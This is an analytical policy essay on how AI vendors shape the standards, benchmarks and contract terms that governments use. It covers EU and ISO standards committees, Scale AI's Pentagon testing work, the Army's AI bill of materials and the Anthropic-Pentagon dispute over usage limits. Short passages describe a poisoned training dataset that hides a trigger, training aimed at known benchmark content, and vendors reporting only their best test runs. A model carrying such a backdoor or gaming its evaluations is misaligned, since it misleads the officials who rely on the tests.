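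The public could respond to a request for information on agent security until 9 March and to a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation until 2 April. CAISI also planned listening sessions on barriers to adoption in particular sectors. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised clients that institutions that engaged early might help shape the standards "before they influence procurement requirements". This advice is sensible for a bank or a vendor, but the people who will deal with a government's agents have few lawyers to give them such advice.

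In November, NIST (2026) published a draft vocabulary for attacks on machine learning systems, including agents, and invited comments until 18 December. (The draft calls them "SI systems", for "super intelligence". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that a September presidential order told agencies to use this term instead of AI, but left existing legal definitions unchanged for now.) NIST intends the vocabulary to inform other standards. If a contract later requires vendors to report every "attack", the vocabulary's technical definition of that word will determine which incidents the government hears about.

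### ISO/IEC 42001 and the cost of a seat

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It includes requirements for policies, responsibilities, risk assessment and internal audits. A certificate shows that a company has these processes, but not that any particular model is accurate. In its circular, OMB prefers "performance standards", which state a required result, where they are feasible and appropriate, so ISO/IEC 42001 fits that policy rather awkwardly.

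The standard came from SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Countries take part through their national standards bodies, and experts draft the text in working groups. Under ISO's rules, a draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating countries vote yes or no, eight can block the draft by voting no.

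Companies have no vote of their own, but they can join the national committees that decide how each country votes. *Bias baked in* (2025), a study by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes how this favours multinationals. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies, while a small firm can usually afford one. Members often pay a fee to the national body and cover their own travel. One participant from a non-profit said it took nine months to get access to the documents.

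There is little public data on who attends SC 42. Corporate Europe Observatory found that a Huawei vice president chaired the committee, and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. A Microsoft employee, Marta Janczarski, edited ISO/IEC 42001. Others review the text and countries vote on it, so an editor cannot simply insert a preferred rule. But a committee usually starts from someone's draft, and companies that already have an internal policy can offer it as the draft.

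### Who sits on the European committee?

European law gives technical standards more force than American policy does. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in education, the courts and other public services, but describes them in broad terms. The European Commission asks standards organisations to fill in the details. It then reviews the result and, if satisfied, lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A product that meets a listed standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. For most high-risk systems, the vendor can assess compliance itself.

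Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee called JTC 21 in June 2021 to write the AI standards. They do not publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and added others whom colleagues had named in posts or who appeared in online profiles for talks and conferences. By January 2025 it had identified 143 people:

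| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The study's headline figure of 55% combines companies and consultancies. Combining them makes some sense because consultants do not have to disclose publicly who pays them, but some consultants may work for small firms or public bodies. Nearly a quarter of the company employees worked for US firms, including four at Microsoft and four at IBM.

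The count is also incomplete. The Commission told the researchers that more than 200 experts were involved, and CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025) put the number at over 300 that May. Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every membership, though several insiders thought the list looked accurate. It saw no reason to expect bias in who reports membership online. That seems too generous, because a consultant has a much stronger motive than a civil servant to advertise committee work on LinkedIn.

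In February 2026, however, the European Commission reported that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts in a later survey, which the committee's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. The Commission gave no response rate, and people who care about inclusion may have been more likely to answer. This result could be compatible with the earlier one if many of the independents were consultants. In January 2025, the Commission had said, in an answer that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes, that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

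Neither count measures influence very well. An expert on one national committee said that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. Another recalled hearing people from seven countries voice similar opinions in a meeting and later realising that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although a delegation's head must present the position its national committee has agreed.

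The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests in standards work. They can join the debates but cannot vote. The workers' representative, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), receives an average of €366,000 a year in operating grants for all its standards work, of which AI is only a part. Still, they hold some important positions. The small-business organisation leads the working group for the standards on risk management and quality management, so the large vendors do not control every part of the process.

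### Secrecy, delay and a shorter procedure

Changes to JTC 21's drafts are much harder to trace than changes to GSA's clause, because the committee's minutes and working papers are not public and its code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about each other. The Commission, whose officials attend the meetings, said it had no data on members' employers. It also argued that drafts and minutes, unlike finished standards, need not be public because only a listed standard has legal effect.

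Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and judged that the Commission meaningfully reviews the standards' substance before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

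The committee's standards were due in August 2025, but Euronews (2025) reported that they would slip into 2026. In a presentation to the Council of the EU, the standards organisations blamed the technical difficulty of the work, the time needed for consensus and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. Some people who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory suspected large technology companies of deliberately delaying the work to keep it at the international level. They offered no proof, and the standards organisations' explanations are plausible enough.

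In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups for final comments. If the national bodies then supported a draft in the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

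Several committee members warned that the change could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. The change may hurt outsiders most at the public enquiry. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) explains that any interested party in a member country can comment at that stage without belonging to the national standards body. But under the shorter procedure, the committee will address those comments in the next version of the standard. If the Commission lists the first version, vendors could rely on a clause that commenters had already shown to be flawed.

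The delay is also a problem because, without standards, companies must work out for themselves what the law requires, which is harder for a small firm than for Microsoft. The standards organisations had to choose between a late standard and a less thoroughly debated one, and either could favour large vendors.

The EU used a different method for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Independent experts, many of them academics, chaired the drafting of a voluntary code of practice in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that model providers had workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs that other groups could not attend. Vendors thus had better access to the drafters than civil society did, but they were not the drafters themselves, whereas a vendor's employee on JTC 21 can edit the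 text.

### Should the companies that use a standard write it?

The case for letting companies help write the standards is partly practical. The European Commission argues that turning legal requirements into specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise", and that companies are the main users of the standards. Rules written without them might require a test that nobody can run or refer to a method that developers have already abandoned. Even Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, who criticises the process, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a law containing all the technical details would be even more complex.

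This argument is strongest for standards that make products work together. If two vendors choose incompatible formats for agents' messages, both may lose customers, so their interests largely match the public's. Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, accept that the European process works well for compatibility and minimum levels of health and safety. Their objection, in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, concerns fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory cites researchers who say the AI Act is the first EU law to use such standards to show compliance with those rights.

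A vendor's engineers may know better than anyone how to measure a difference in error rates between men and women, but that expertise does not give them the authority to decide how large a difference the public should tolerate, and their employer pays for any reduction. Civil society groups have no special authority to decide it either. In a democracy the decision belongs to legislators or to officials who answer to them, but the AI Act often leaves such limits vague.

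Some committee members recognise the problem. The AI Act lets developers process sensitive personal data to correct bias, but only where this is "strictly necessary". Davenport, the leader of the working group on data, explains in the presentation *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* why the group did not standardise this provision. It is a conditional permission rather than a requirement, and the committee did not know how to standardise such words. Davenport adds that "help would be welcomed".

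### One clause taken apart

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows why the definition of risk matters. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and focuses on health, safety and fundamental rights.

A hypothetical system flags benefit claims for suspected fraud. Each year it wrongly flags 200 people, who lose a month's payment. The errors cost the vendor €150,000 in complaints and penalties. Halving them would cost €400,000 a year.

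The vendor would spend €400,000 to save itself €75,000, so it has no reason to make the improvement if it considers only its own risk. The same money would also spare 100 people from going a month without benefits, at €4,000 per person. Whoever decides must still judge whether that is worth paying, but the calculation lets them take the claimants' losses into account.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not ignore such people. It requires an organisation to assess AI's possible effects on individuals and society, and to take the results into account. But the organisation sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. A clause on risk assessment therefore contains several choices, only some of which an engineer is qualified to make:

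| Choice | Is it technical? | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose losses count | No | Legislation |
| How to estimate the error rate | Yes | Statistics and representative test data |
| How certain the estimate must be | Partly | Statistics can give the chance of each mistake, but someone must weigh passing a bad system against rejecting a good one |
| How to compare many small harms with a few severe ones | No | A public decision, informed by the people affected |
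| How much risk may remain | No | The law, or the agency that buys the system |
| What records to keep | Mostly | Engineers and auditors, though who may read the records is a political question |

In Europe, the question of whose losses count was decided against the companies that wanted to reuse the international text. An expert active on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology companies had made a "big push" to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the AI Act's quality management standard. The argument delayed work on the European standard for more than a year. The committee eventually agreed to go through the international text line by line and depart from it where European law required.

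The European Commission then ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the purpose because the standard used a different concept of risk and had a different overall objective. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 6* (2024) reported that, to clarify the definition of risk, the Commission was also amending its formal request to the committee.

According to the same expert, nobody on the international committee had challenged the definition until it came up in the context of a law. A US agency that cites ISO/IEC 42001 in a contract has no equivalent of the AI Act to correct the definition, so the contracting officer would have to specify whose losses count and how much risk may remain.

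## Who designs the tests that a vendor's AI must pass?

After an agency decides how much risk to accept, it must find out whether a product stays within that limit. For language models, it usually relies on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Whoever builds a benchmark makes many small decisions that can affect which products pass, even if the contract stays the same.

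### What a test settles

The Pentagon's 2020 principles call for AI that is reliable within well-defined uses. Suppose an Army unit wants a model to summarise after-action reports, which record what happened in an operation and what went wrong. Someone must make at least five choices before anyone can say whether the model is reliable.

| Choice | Options for the summariser | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
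| Task | Summarise one report, or find patterns across fifty | A model may do the first well and the second badly |
| Data | Tidy typed reports, or hurried notes full of abbreviations | The vendor may suggest the kind its model handles best |
| Score | Share of statements that are true, or share of important facts included | A summary that leaves out a casualty can still be entirely true |
| Threshold | 90%, 95% or 99% | It determines which products pass |
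| Who runs the test | Vendor, agency or independent laboratory | A vendor could run the test ten times and report the best result |

Vendors can help a good deal with the task, the data and the score, because they know where models tend to fail. Officials should set the passing threshold, as they should the acceptable level of risk in a technical standard, because it determines how many omitted casualties are tolerable.

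Testers also need questions that the developer has not seen. For image recognition, they can set aside labelled pictures and count the model's mistakes. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing* (2024) explains that language models are harder to test because a model may give five factually accurate answers that differ in meaning because of their wording, so there is no single correct answer to compare them with. People then have to judge the answers, and whoever designs the test must also choose the judges.

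### What Scale AI agreed to build

On 20 February 2024, Scale AI announced that it would create a framework for testing large language models for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the successor to the Joint AI Center. Scale, a San Francisco company, prepares training data for AI developers and sells AI platforms to the government. It promised to develop benchmarks for military uses, build them into its own testing platform and support the CDAO's testing strategy. The contract was for one year, and the announcement gave no price, as Demarest (2024) noted.

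According to DefenseScoop, people inside the Pentagon would help write pairs of prompts and responses. Several layers of reviewers would then check that each response was as good as one would expect from a person in the military. Scale and the CDAO would hold these pairs back, run existing models against them and record the results on model cards describing where each model worked best. They planned to automate much of this so that they could assess each new model as it arrived. Eventually, a model in use would alert officials if it began to go beyond the subjects the tests had covered.

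This division of labour was sensible because military staff know the terminology and Scale knew how to build evaluation data. But the public descriptions leave out who would set the pass mark. Scale said the measurements would help identify models "ready to support military applications", and someone has to choose the threshold for "ready".

### Scale's other customers

Scale already had a large financial interest in what the Pentagon bought. In 2022 the Joint AI Center awarded it an agreement worth nearly $250 million to provide its technology to federal agencies. In its 2024 announcement, Scale also named Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere as organisations that trusted it. All five develop models that the Pentagon might want to test.

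Scale could therefore help write both a model's training data and the benchmark used to test it. If the benchmark contained many questions about moving fuel, for example, staff who knew this could produce training data on fuel logistics for a developer without leaking any questions. The developer's model would then score higher, but it might be no better at other military work.

All three kinds of organizational conflict of interest could arise here. Scale might evaluate its own or its customers' products, it would see test data that other bidders could not, and its benchmarks might become requirements for contracts it could win, which would be biased ground rules. Neither Scale's announcement nor the reports by DefenseScoop and Demarest describe any safeguards, such as separating the staff who wrote tests from those who produced training data. Agencies seldom publish such plans, so the CDAO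 may have required safeguards that these sources don't mention.

GovConWire reports that Scale had worked with the CDAO on a series of prototype agreements called "other transactions", which generally fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. If the testing contract was one of them, the regulation's conflict-of-interest rules did not automatically apply.

Scale's sales to the military have since grown. In September 2025 it won a five-year agreement worth up to $100 million, starting with a $40.7 million CDAO project to prepare data, according to Dataconomy (2025). The agreement also covers Donovan, Scale's platform for running AI agents on military tasks. Scale AI says a separate Army contract includes testing and evaluation, along with data labelling, model development and Donovan.

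Scale AI also recommended in a policy paper that the government mandate risk-based testing for any LLM on a government network, with a higher bar for intelligence analysis than for routine reports. Many independent experts would probably agree. Scale sells tests, and the mandate would create a large market for them, so the company could gain from a stricter rule.

Scale's conflict of interest grew in June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of the company for about $14.3 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. The one-year testing contract should have ended by then, so the deal probably didn't influence the original benchmarks. It matters for any later use of them, because a company is likely to find it harder to give a bad mark to its largest shareholder than to one customer among many.

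### Is the framework in use?

The Pentagon does not appear to have published any benchmarks, scores or model cards from Scale's framework. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), published ten months into the contract, still listed "limited test and evaluation techniques" among the technical problems with generative AI. It recommended putting test teams into pilot projects and did not mention Scale, though it was only a short summary. CDO Magazine described Scale's work as continuing in 2025.

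Outside experts found the Pentagon's existing AI testing inadequate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urged the Pentagon to move beyond "vendor-led or ad hoc evaluations", lead the testing itself, and set standard safety thresholds for purchases. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* argued that the Pentagon still had no good way to tell whether AI works in real conditions.

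In March 2026 the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for something very similar to what Scale had promised. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) describes their request, called MYSTIC DEPOT, for benchmarks and an evaluation harness, the software that feeds tasks to a model and scores the results. The Pentagon would have had less reason to ask if it already had a framework it was happy with, but the request doesn't prove that Scale's framework failed. That framework may have been too narrow, or officials may have wanted one that would work with any company's products and on classified networks.

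### Ninety days to measure objectivity

In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) gave the CDAO 90 days, until 9 April, to create benchmarks for "model objectivity", which would become a main criterion for choosing models to buy. The order was aimed at ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and it appeared in the same paragraph as the order on "any lawful use" terms.

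Such a benchmark would be fairly easy to build for some questions. A tester could ask about the range of a well-known missile, or ask the same question about two political parties and compare the tone of the answers. Military staff also need judgments that nobody can check in advance. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes a critic who asked what objectivity means "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities". If analysts disagree about whether a foreign government is bluffing, a benchmark with one approved answer would reward models for agreeing with whoever wrote the benchmark. The writer could be a vendor that knows what its model tends to say, or an official who wants the administration's view confirmed.

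The CDAO does not appear to have made any such benchmark public. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), which the office's head gave to a House subcommittee five weeks after the deadline, describes the strategy at length but does not mention objectivity. According to Harper, the Pentagon's October templates for the White House's "unbiased AI principles" help staff choose which documents to request, specify what bidders should submit and supply wording for the contract. The templates would let an official read a vendor's account of its model's neutrality, but they don't provide a score for comparing two models.

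The CDAO may have issued benchmarks internally, and parts of the strategy are classified. Without a published text or list of contributors, outsiders cannot tell whether vendors helped write any benchmarks. The order may also have been too difficult to carry out in three months.

The Pentagon ran its own comparison of models that spring, while looking for a replacement for Anthropic's. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official gave no metrics or interim rankings but said the department might publish the final evaluation. Military users tried the models, so the vendors had less control than they would have had over a test they designed themselves. But the Pentagon did not disclose its measures, so bidders and the public could not tell whether, or how much, objectivity counted.

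### Washington State requires access for testers

Washington State's facial recognition law, which Governor Jay Inslee signed on 31 March 2020, leaves the tests to outsiders and requires the vendor to give them access. Washington State Legislature's *An act relating to the use of facial recognition services* (2020) makes state and local agencies responsible for accountability reports, operational and independent testing, staff training and human review. GeekWire reported that the sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, also worked for Microsoft. Microsoft and Amazon, both based in the state, were developing facial recognition, and leaders at both had called for regulation.

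The law firm Honigman explains that the law requires vendors to provide enough technical information and access for outsiders to test accuracy and fairness, but lets them do so in a way that protects proprietary data. Nguyen overstated this requirement when telling GeekWire that the law required a company "to expose their underlying data" so that others could test it for accuracy. The main tool is an application programming interface, a connection through which a tester can submit photographs and record the matches. A tester could discover that a system misidentifies dark-skinned women more often than other people without seeing the photographs used to train it.

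This right is still valuable because a vendor cannot restrict the tests to photographs it has chosen. The law is weaker on what happens after the tests. According to *Washington State Facial Recognition Law*, a guide from the identity-verification company Shufti, a vendor has 90 days to address a disparity that testers find, but the law names no enforcement body and sets no penalties. It also sets no maximum error rate.

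Inslee vetoed a section that would have created a task force to study, among other things, the technology's "quality, accuracy, and efficacy". Inside Privacy reports that he cited a lack of funding and suggested that legislators work with the Ruckelshaus Center instead. The veto did not affect the right to test, but it prevented the creation of a public body that could have examined the results.

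Microsoft's interest in the 2020 law is clearer when compared with a much more restrictive bill that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and groups representing immigrants, Muslims and criminal defence lawyers supported in 2019. Biometric Update reported that a Microsoft lawyer told legislators the bill would block beneficial government uses, and that the company's president, Brad Smith, declined to support a moratorium on police use. The 2020 law let the market continue under conditions that Microsoft could probably meet. However, those conditions expose its products to unfriendly testers, which is more than most vendors accept voluntarily. Nguyen's job also does not show that Microsoft wrote them.

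### The Army's component list becomes a "baseball card"

Testers with access to a finished product may still not know what to look for. In 2023 the U.S. Army proposed that vendors supply an "AI bill of materials", an itemised list of what went into a system. The proposal was part of Project Linchpin, a programme to deliver trusted AI to the Army. Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024) describes three parts of the bill: a list of software components, a description of the model (including its architecture, training data, settings and intended use), and a record of where the data came from.

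Suppose researchers discovered that someone had planted misleading images in a public dataset so that a model trained on it would fail to detect tanks with a certain marking. With complete lists of training datasets, the Army could search for every model trained on that one. An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the problem, because the model would work normally until the marking appeared in an image.

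In April 2024, the Army was scaling back the plan after meetings with defence contractors and would ask for a much shorter "AI summary card" (C4ISRNET, 2024). Young Bang, the senior Army acquisition official behind the original idea, compared the card to a baseball card with some statistics about the algorithm and its intended use. He told Breaking Defense that it was "not as detailed or necessarily as threatening to industry about IP" (intellectual property).

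The evidence of vendor influence is unusually good here, because industry objected to an earlier plan and the responsible official linked the change to industry's concern. It is less certain that the change harmed the public. A full list could have revealed trade secrets or deterred some companies from bidding, and Breaking Defense's *‘AI-BOM’ bombs* reported that the Army said it would build up its own ability to find bad code and "poisoned" data. In-house checks are a partial substitute at best, because they can find some problems in a product but may not reveal where its training data came from. The Army could perhaps have asked for the full list in confidence and published only the card.

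The gap remained two years later. In April 2026, Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Navy officer's guide for programme managers, recommended a standard for AI bills of materials.

### Guidelines tried out on vendors' projects

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which awards prototype contracts to commercial technology companies, let vendors help at an earlier stage. In March 2020 it began trying out the Pentagon's new AI principles on its own projects, and it published the resulting guidelines in November 2021. It wrote them with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, according to VentureBeat (2021). The guidelines include worksheets that prompt officials and companies to work through questions about a system during planning, development and deployment.

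Two projects served as case studies. Quantifind's *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department's "Ethical Principles for AI"* says that Google, Jenoptik and Enlitic supplied technology for the healthcare project, while Quantifind worked on the one about foreign influence campaigns. The U.S. Air Force's *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'* says that Quantifind also gave DIU feedback on the guidelines during its project.

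A trial like this can show that a question is unclear or requires records that nobody keeps. Quantifind based its comments on using the guidelines, which usually produces better advice than reading a draft. But the trial had a built-in bias, since every company in it had already won a DIU project and had a reason to keep its customer happy. People affected by the systems would have noticed other problems.

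The risk of capture was fairly low because the worksheets mostly list what teams should consider and record, and set no pass mark that Quantifind could have lowered. This also means a company could complete every worksheet carefully and still deliver a system that makes too many mistakes.

### Building a test and deciding who passes

The four questions for telling capture from useful advice give different results for the five cases:

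| Case | Would it judge the vendors involved? | Effect on purpose and rivals | Agreement from informed people with no stake | Check by someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale's framework | Probably, along with Scale's customers | Unknown without the benchmarks; Scale's own platform could gain an advantage | Military staff helped with the data; no outside reviewer named | Possible if the Pentagon can run the tests without Scale |
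| Objectivity benchmarks | Yes, any vendor that sells models to the Pentagon | Unknown | Unknown | Not by outsiders until someone publishes them |
| Washington State law | Yes, if Microsoft sold to agencies there | Added a check, but allowed uses that the rival bill would have stopped | Disputed; the ACLU wanted stricter limits | Yes, but with weak enforcement |
| Army component list | Yes | Weakened the Army's ability to trace data | No sign of it for the shorter card | Partly, through the Army's own checks |
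| DIU guidelines | Yes, on their own projects | Kept the purpose | University researchers helped to write them | Yes, by DIU, which also promotes adoption |

A vendor can build a test without deciding who passes, provided that officials set the threshold, keep the held-out data and see every result, including failed runs. These jobs are hard to separate in MYSTIC DEPOT. The request calls for assessment "against government-defined criteria", but according to ExecutiveGov, the companies must also work out requirements, break the work into measurable tasks, define how to score the answers and establish baselines.

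A company can weaken a threshold set by officials through its choice of scoring method. If officials require the report summariser to score 95%, a model will pass much more easily when the company measures the share of its statements that are true than when it measures the share of important facts it includes. Officials would have to approve the scoring method as well as the threshold, and understand the method well enough to recognise how it affects the score.

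The request provides some protection by requiring companies to make their benchmarks resistant to gaming, set baselines using open models and provide training materials. Since anyone can download an open model, another laboratory could rerun the baseline and check the score.

The government can also get tests from sources other than AI vendors. Researchers at Virginia Tech developed a test harness for the Pentagon, according to Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024). In July 2026, NIST announced a platform that will grade models on data exclusive to it, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). Congress has told the Pentagon to create its own framework for assessing models, which must also cover the use of other agencies' assessments. Under U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, the Secretary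 must appoint organisations within the department to lead on particular uses of AI, taking into account whether they can set assessment standards.

Government testing of AI requires staff. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. By then the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, though the military services and agencies handle much of the work themselves. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute criticised the Pentagon for halving its independent office for operational testing. With so few specialists, even officials who owned a benchmark outright could still need the company that built it to run the tests and explain the results.

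## Who decides the permitted uses when a vendor's terms and the government's disagree?

A vendor's usage policy can prohibit some of what an agency wants to do with a model, even if the model passes every test the agency sets. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to remove two restrictions from the policy it applied to the Pentagon, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether that response was lawful.

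### How a usage policy becomes a contract term

A usage policy normally starts as part of a vendor's standard terms and binds whoever accepts them, which may not be the government. The best public account of how this worked at the Pentagon is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin wrote in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude models for national security work, through the platforms of other companies, which had agreed to Anthropic's policy. The developer's terms therefore passed up the chain of contracts to the government, the reverse of a flowdown, in which the government's terms pass down to the developer.

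A usage policy can be stricter than the law because a contract can rule out uses that the law allows, just as a software licence can cap the number of users although no statute does. An agency that ignores such a term may be in breach of contract, but it has not necessarily broken any other law.

Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for commercial customers. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

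Lin found that Anthropic could not technically enforce these two limits or see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov had a monitoring tool that scored prompts for risk, but the tool could not intervene and Anthropic had no access to the scores. The company would probably have learned of a violation only if someone told it.

### "Any lawful use"

The Pentagon set out to remove vendors' usage limits in its AI strategy of 9 January 2026. In one section, it promises to replace "Utopian Idealism" about responsible AI with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Its 2020 principles had described responsible AI mostly as the Pentagon's own duties, such as keeping systems traceable and people accountable. The new section mostly restricts what vendors may build into a model or write into its terms. In it, the Pentagon rejects ideological "tuning" and calls for models free of usage limits that could restrict lawful military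 applications. It also orders officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by 8 July.

Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) explains that under this language, AI has to meet only the legal standard that applies to military force in general. But the strategy did not explicitly cancel the Pentagon's existing policy on human control of autonomous weapons. The article warns that commanders might interpret the combination differently or ignore the older policy.

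Under an "any lawful use" term, the Pentagon is still bound by statutes, the laws of war and its own directives, but the vendor cannot add further restrictions. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directives, so it keeps control of those limits. A practical argument for the term is that a headquarters using models from five vendors would otherwise have to keep track of five sets of prohibitions.

### What Anthropic refused, and why

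The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. From December to March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

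Amodei's objection to using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare was mainly technical. Anthropic had concluded from training and testing Claude that it was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. A developer knows more about its model's reliability than a customer does, and the objection could no longer apply as models improve.

The surveillance objection relied much more on a view about what the law should be. Amodei argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". If an agency lawfully obtains records on a million people and an analyst needs ten minutes per file, reading them all would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. In practice, the agency therefore reads only the files of people it has some reason to suspect. A model could read every file in a short time, so without any change in the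 law, most of those people would lose the protection that this limit had given them.

Anthropic also gave a technical reason for limiting surveillance, saying that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But its engineers have no special authority on how much surveillance a democracy should accept. The company also said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", a moral position that doesn't depend on test results.

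Anthropic's attempt at flexibility seems to have backfired. Michael later stated that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic was offering a way around its own prohibition, but Michael described it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The Pentagon's complaint seems fair on this point, because a commander can plan around a fixed rule in advance, while exceptions by telephone make the operation depend on the vendor's answer. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy.

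### From a deadline to a designation

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

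Those two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Claude as dangerous to the military and the other as essential to it.

Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely and reliably. The next afternoon, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then ordered that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

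The formal finding came on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memorandum by Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic. He argued in it that Anthropic's terms gave the company an "operational veto", that it might disable or alter the model during a military operation, and that it had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

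### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws that use different definitions and send challenges to different courts, so the company had to sue twice. The first suit, before Lin in California, also challenged the President's order and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. The second went straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which decided it in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049.

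| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of Title 10, first enacted for defence systems in the 2011 defence act | Section 4713 of Title 41, from a 2018 act that covers federal agencies generally |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the law covers | Sabotage, malicious functions or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or otherwise manipulating a product |
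| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Freedom of speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic's public criticism | The Pentagon acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Notice | The government should have given it before acting | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Result | Designation and contractor ban struck down; every agency found to have issued a final order cutting off Anthropic also lost | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain upheld |

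Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and not at a company arguing openly over contract terms. The government had also abandoned its most alarming claim, the warning about backdoors in Michael's memorandum. It was undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the Pentagon tested each new version before use. By the end of the case, the government's argument rested on its loss of trust in Anthropic.

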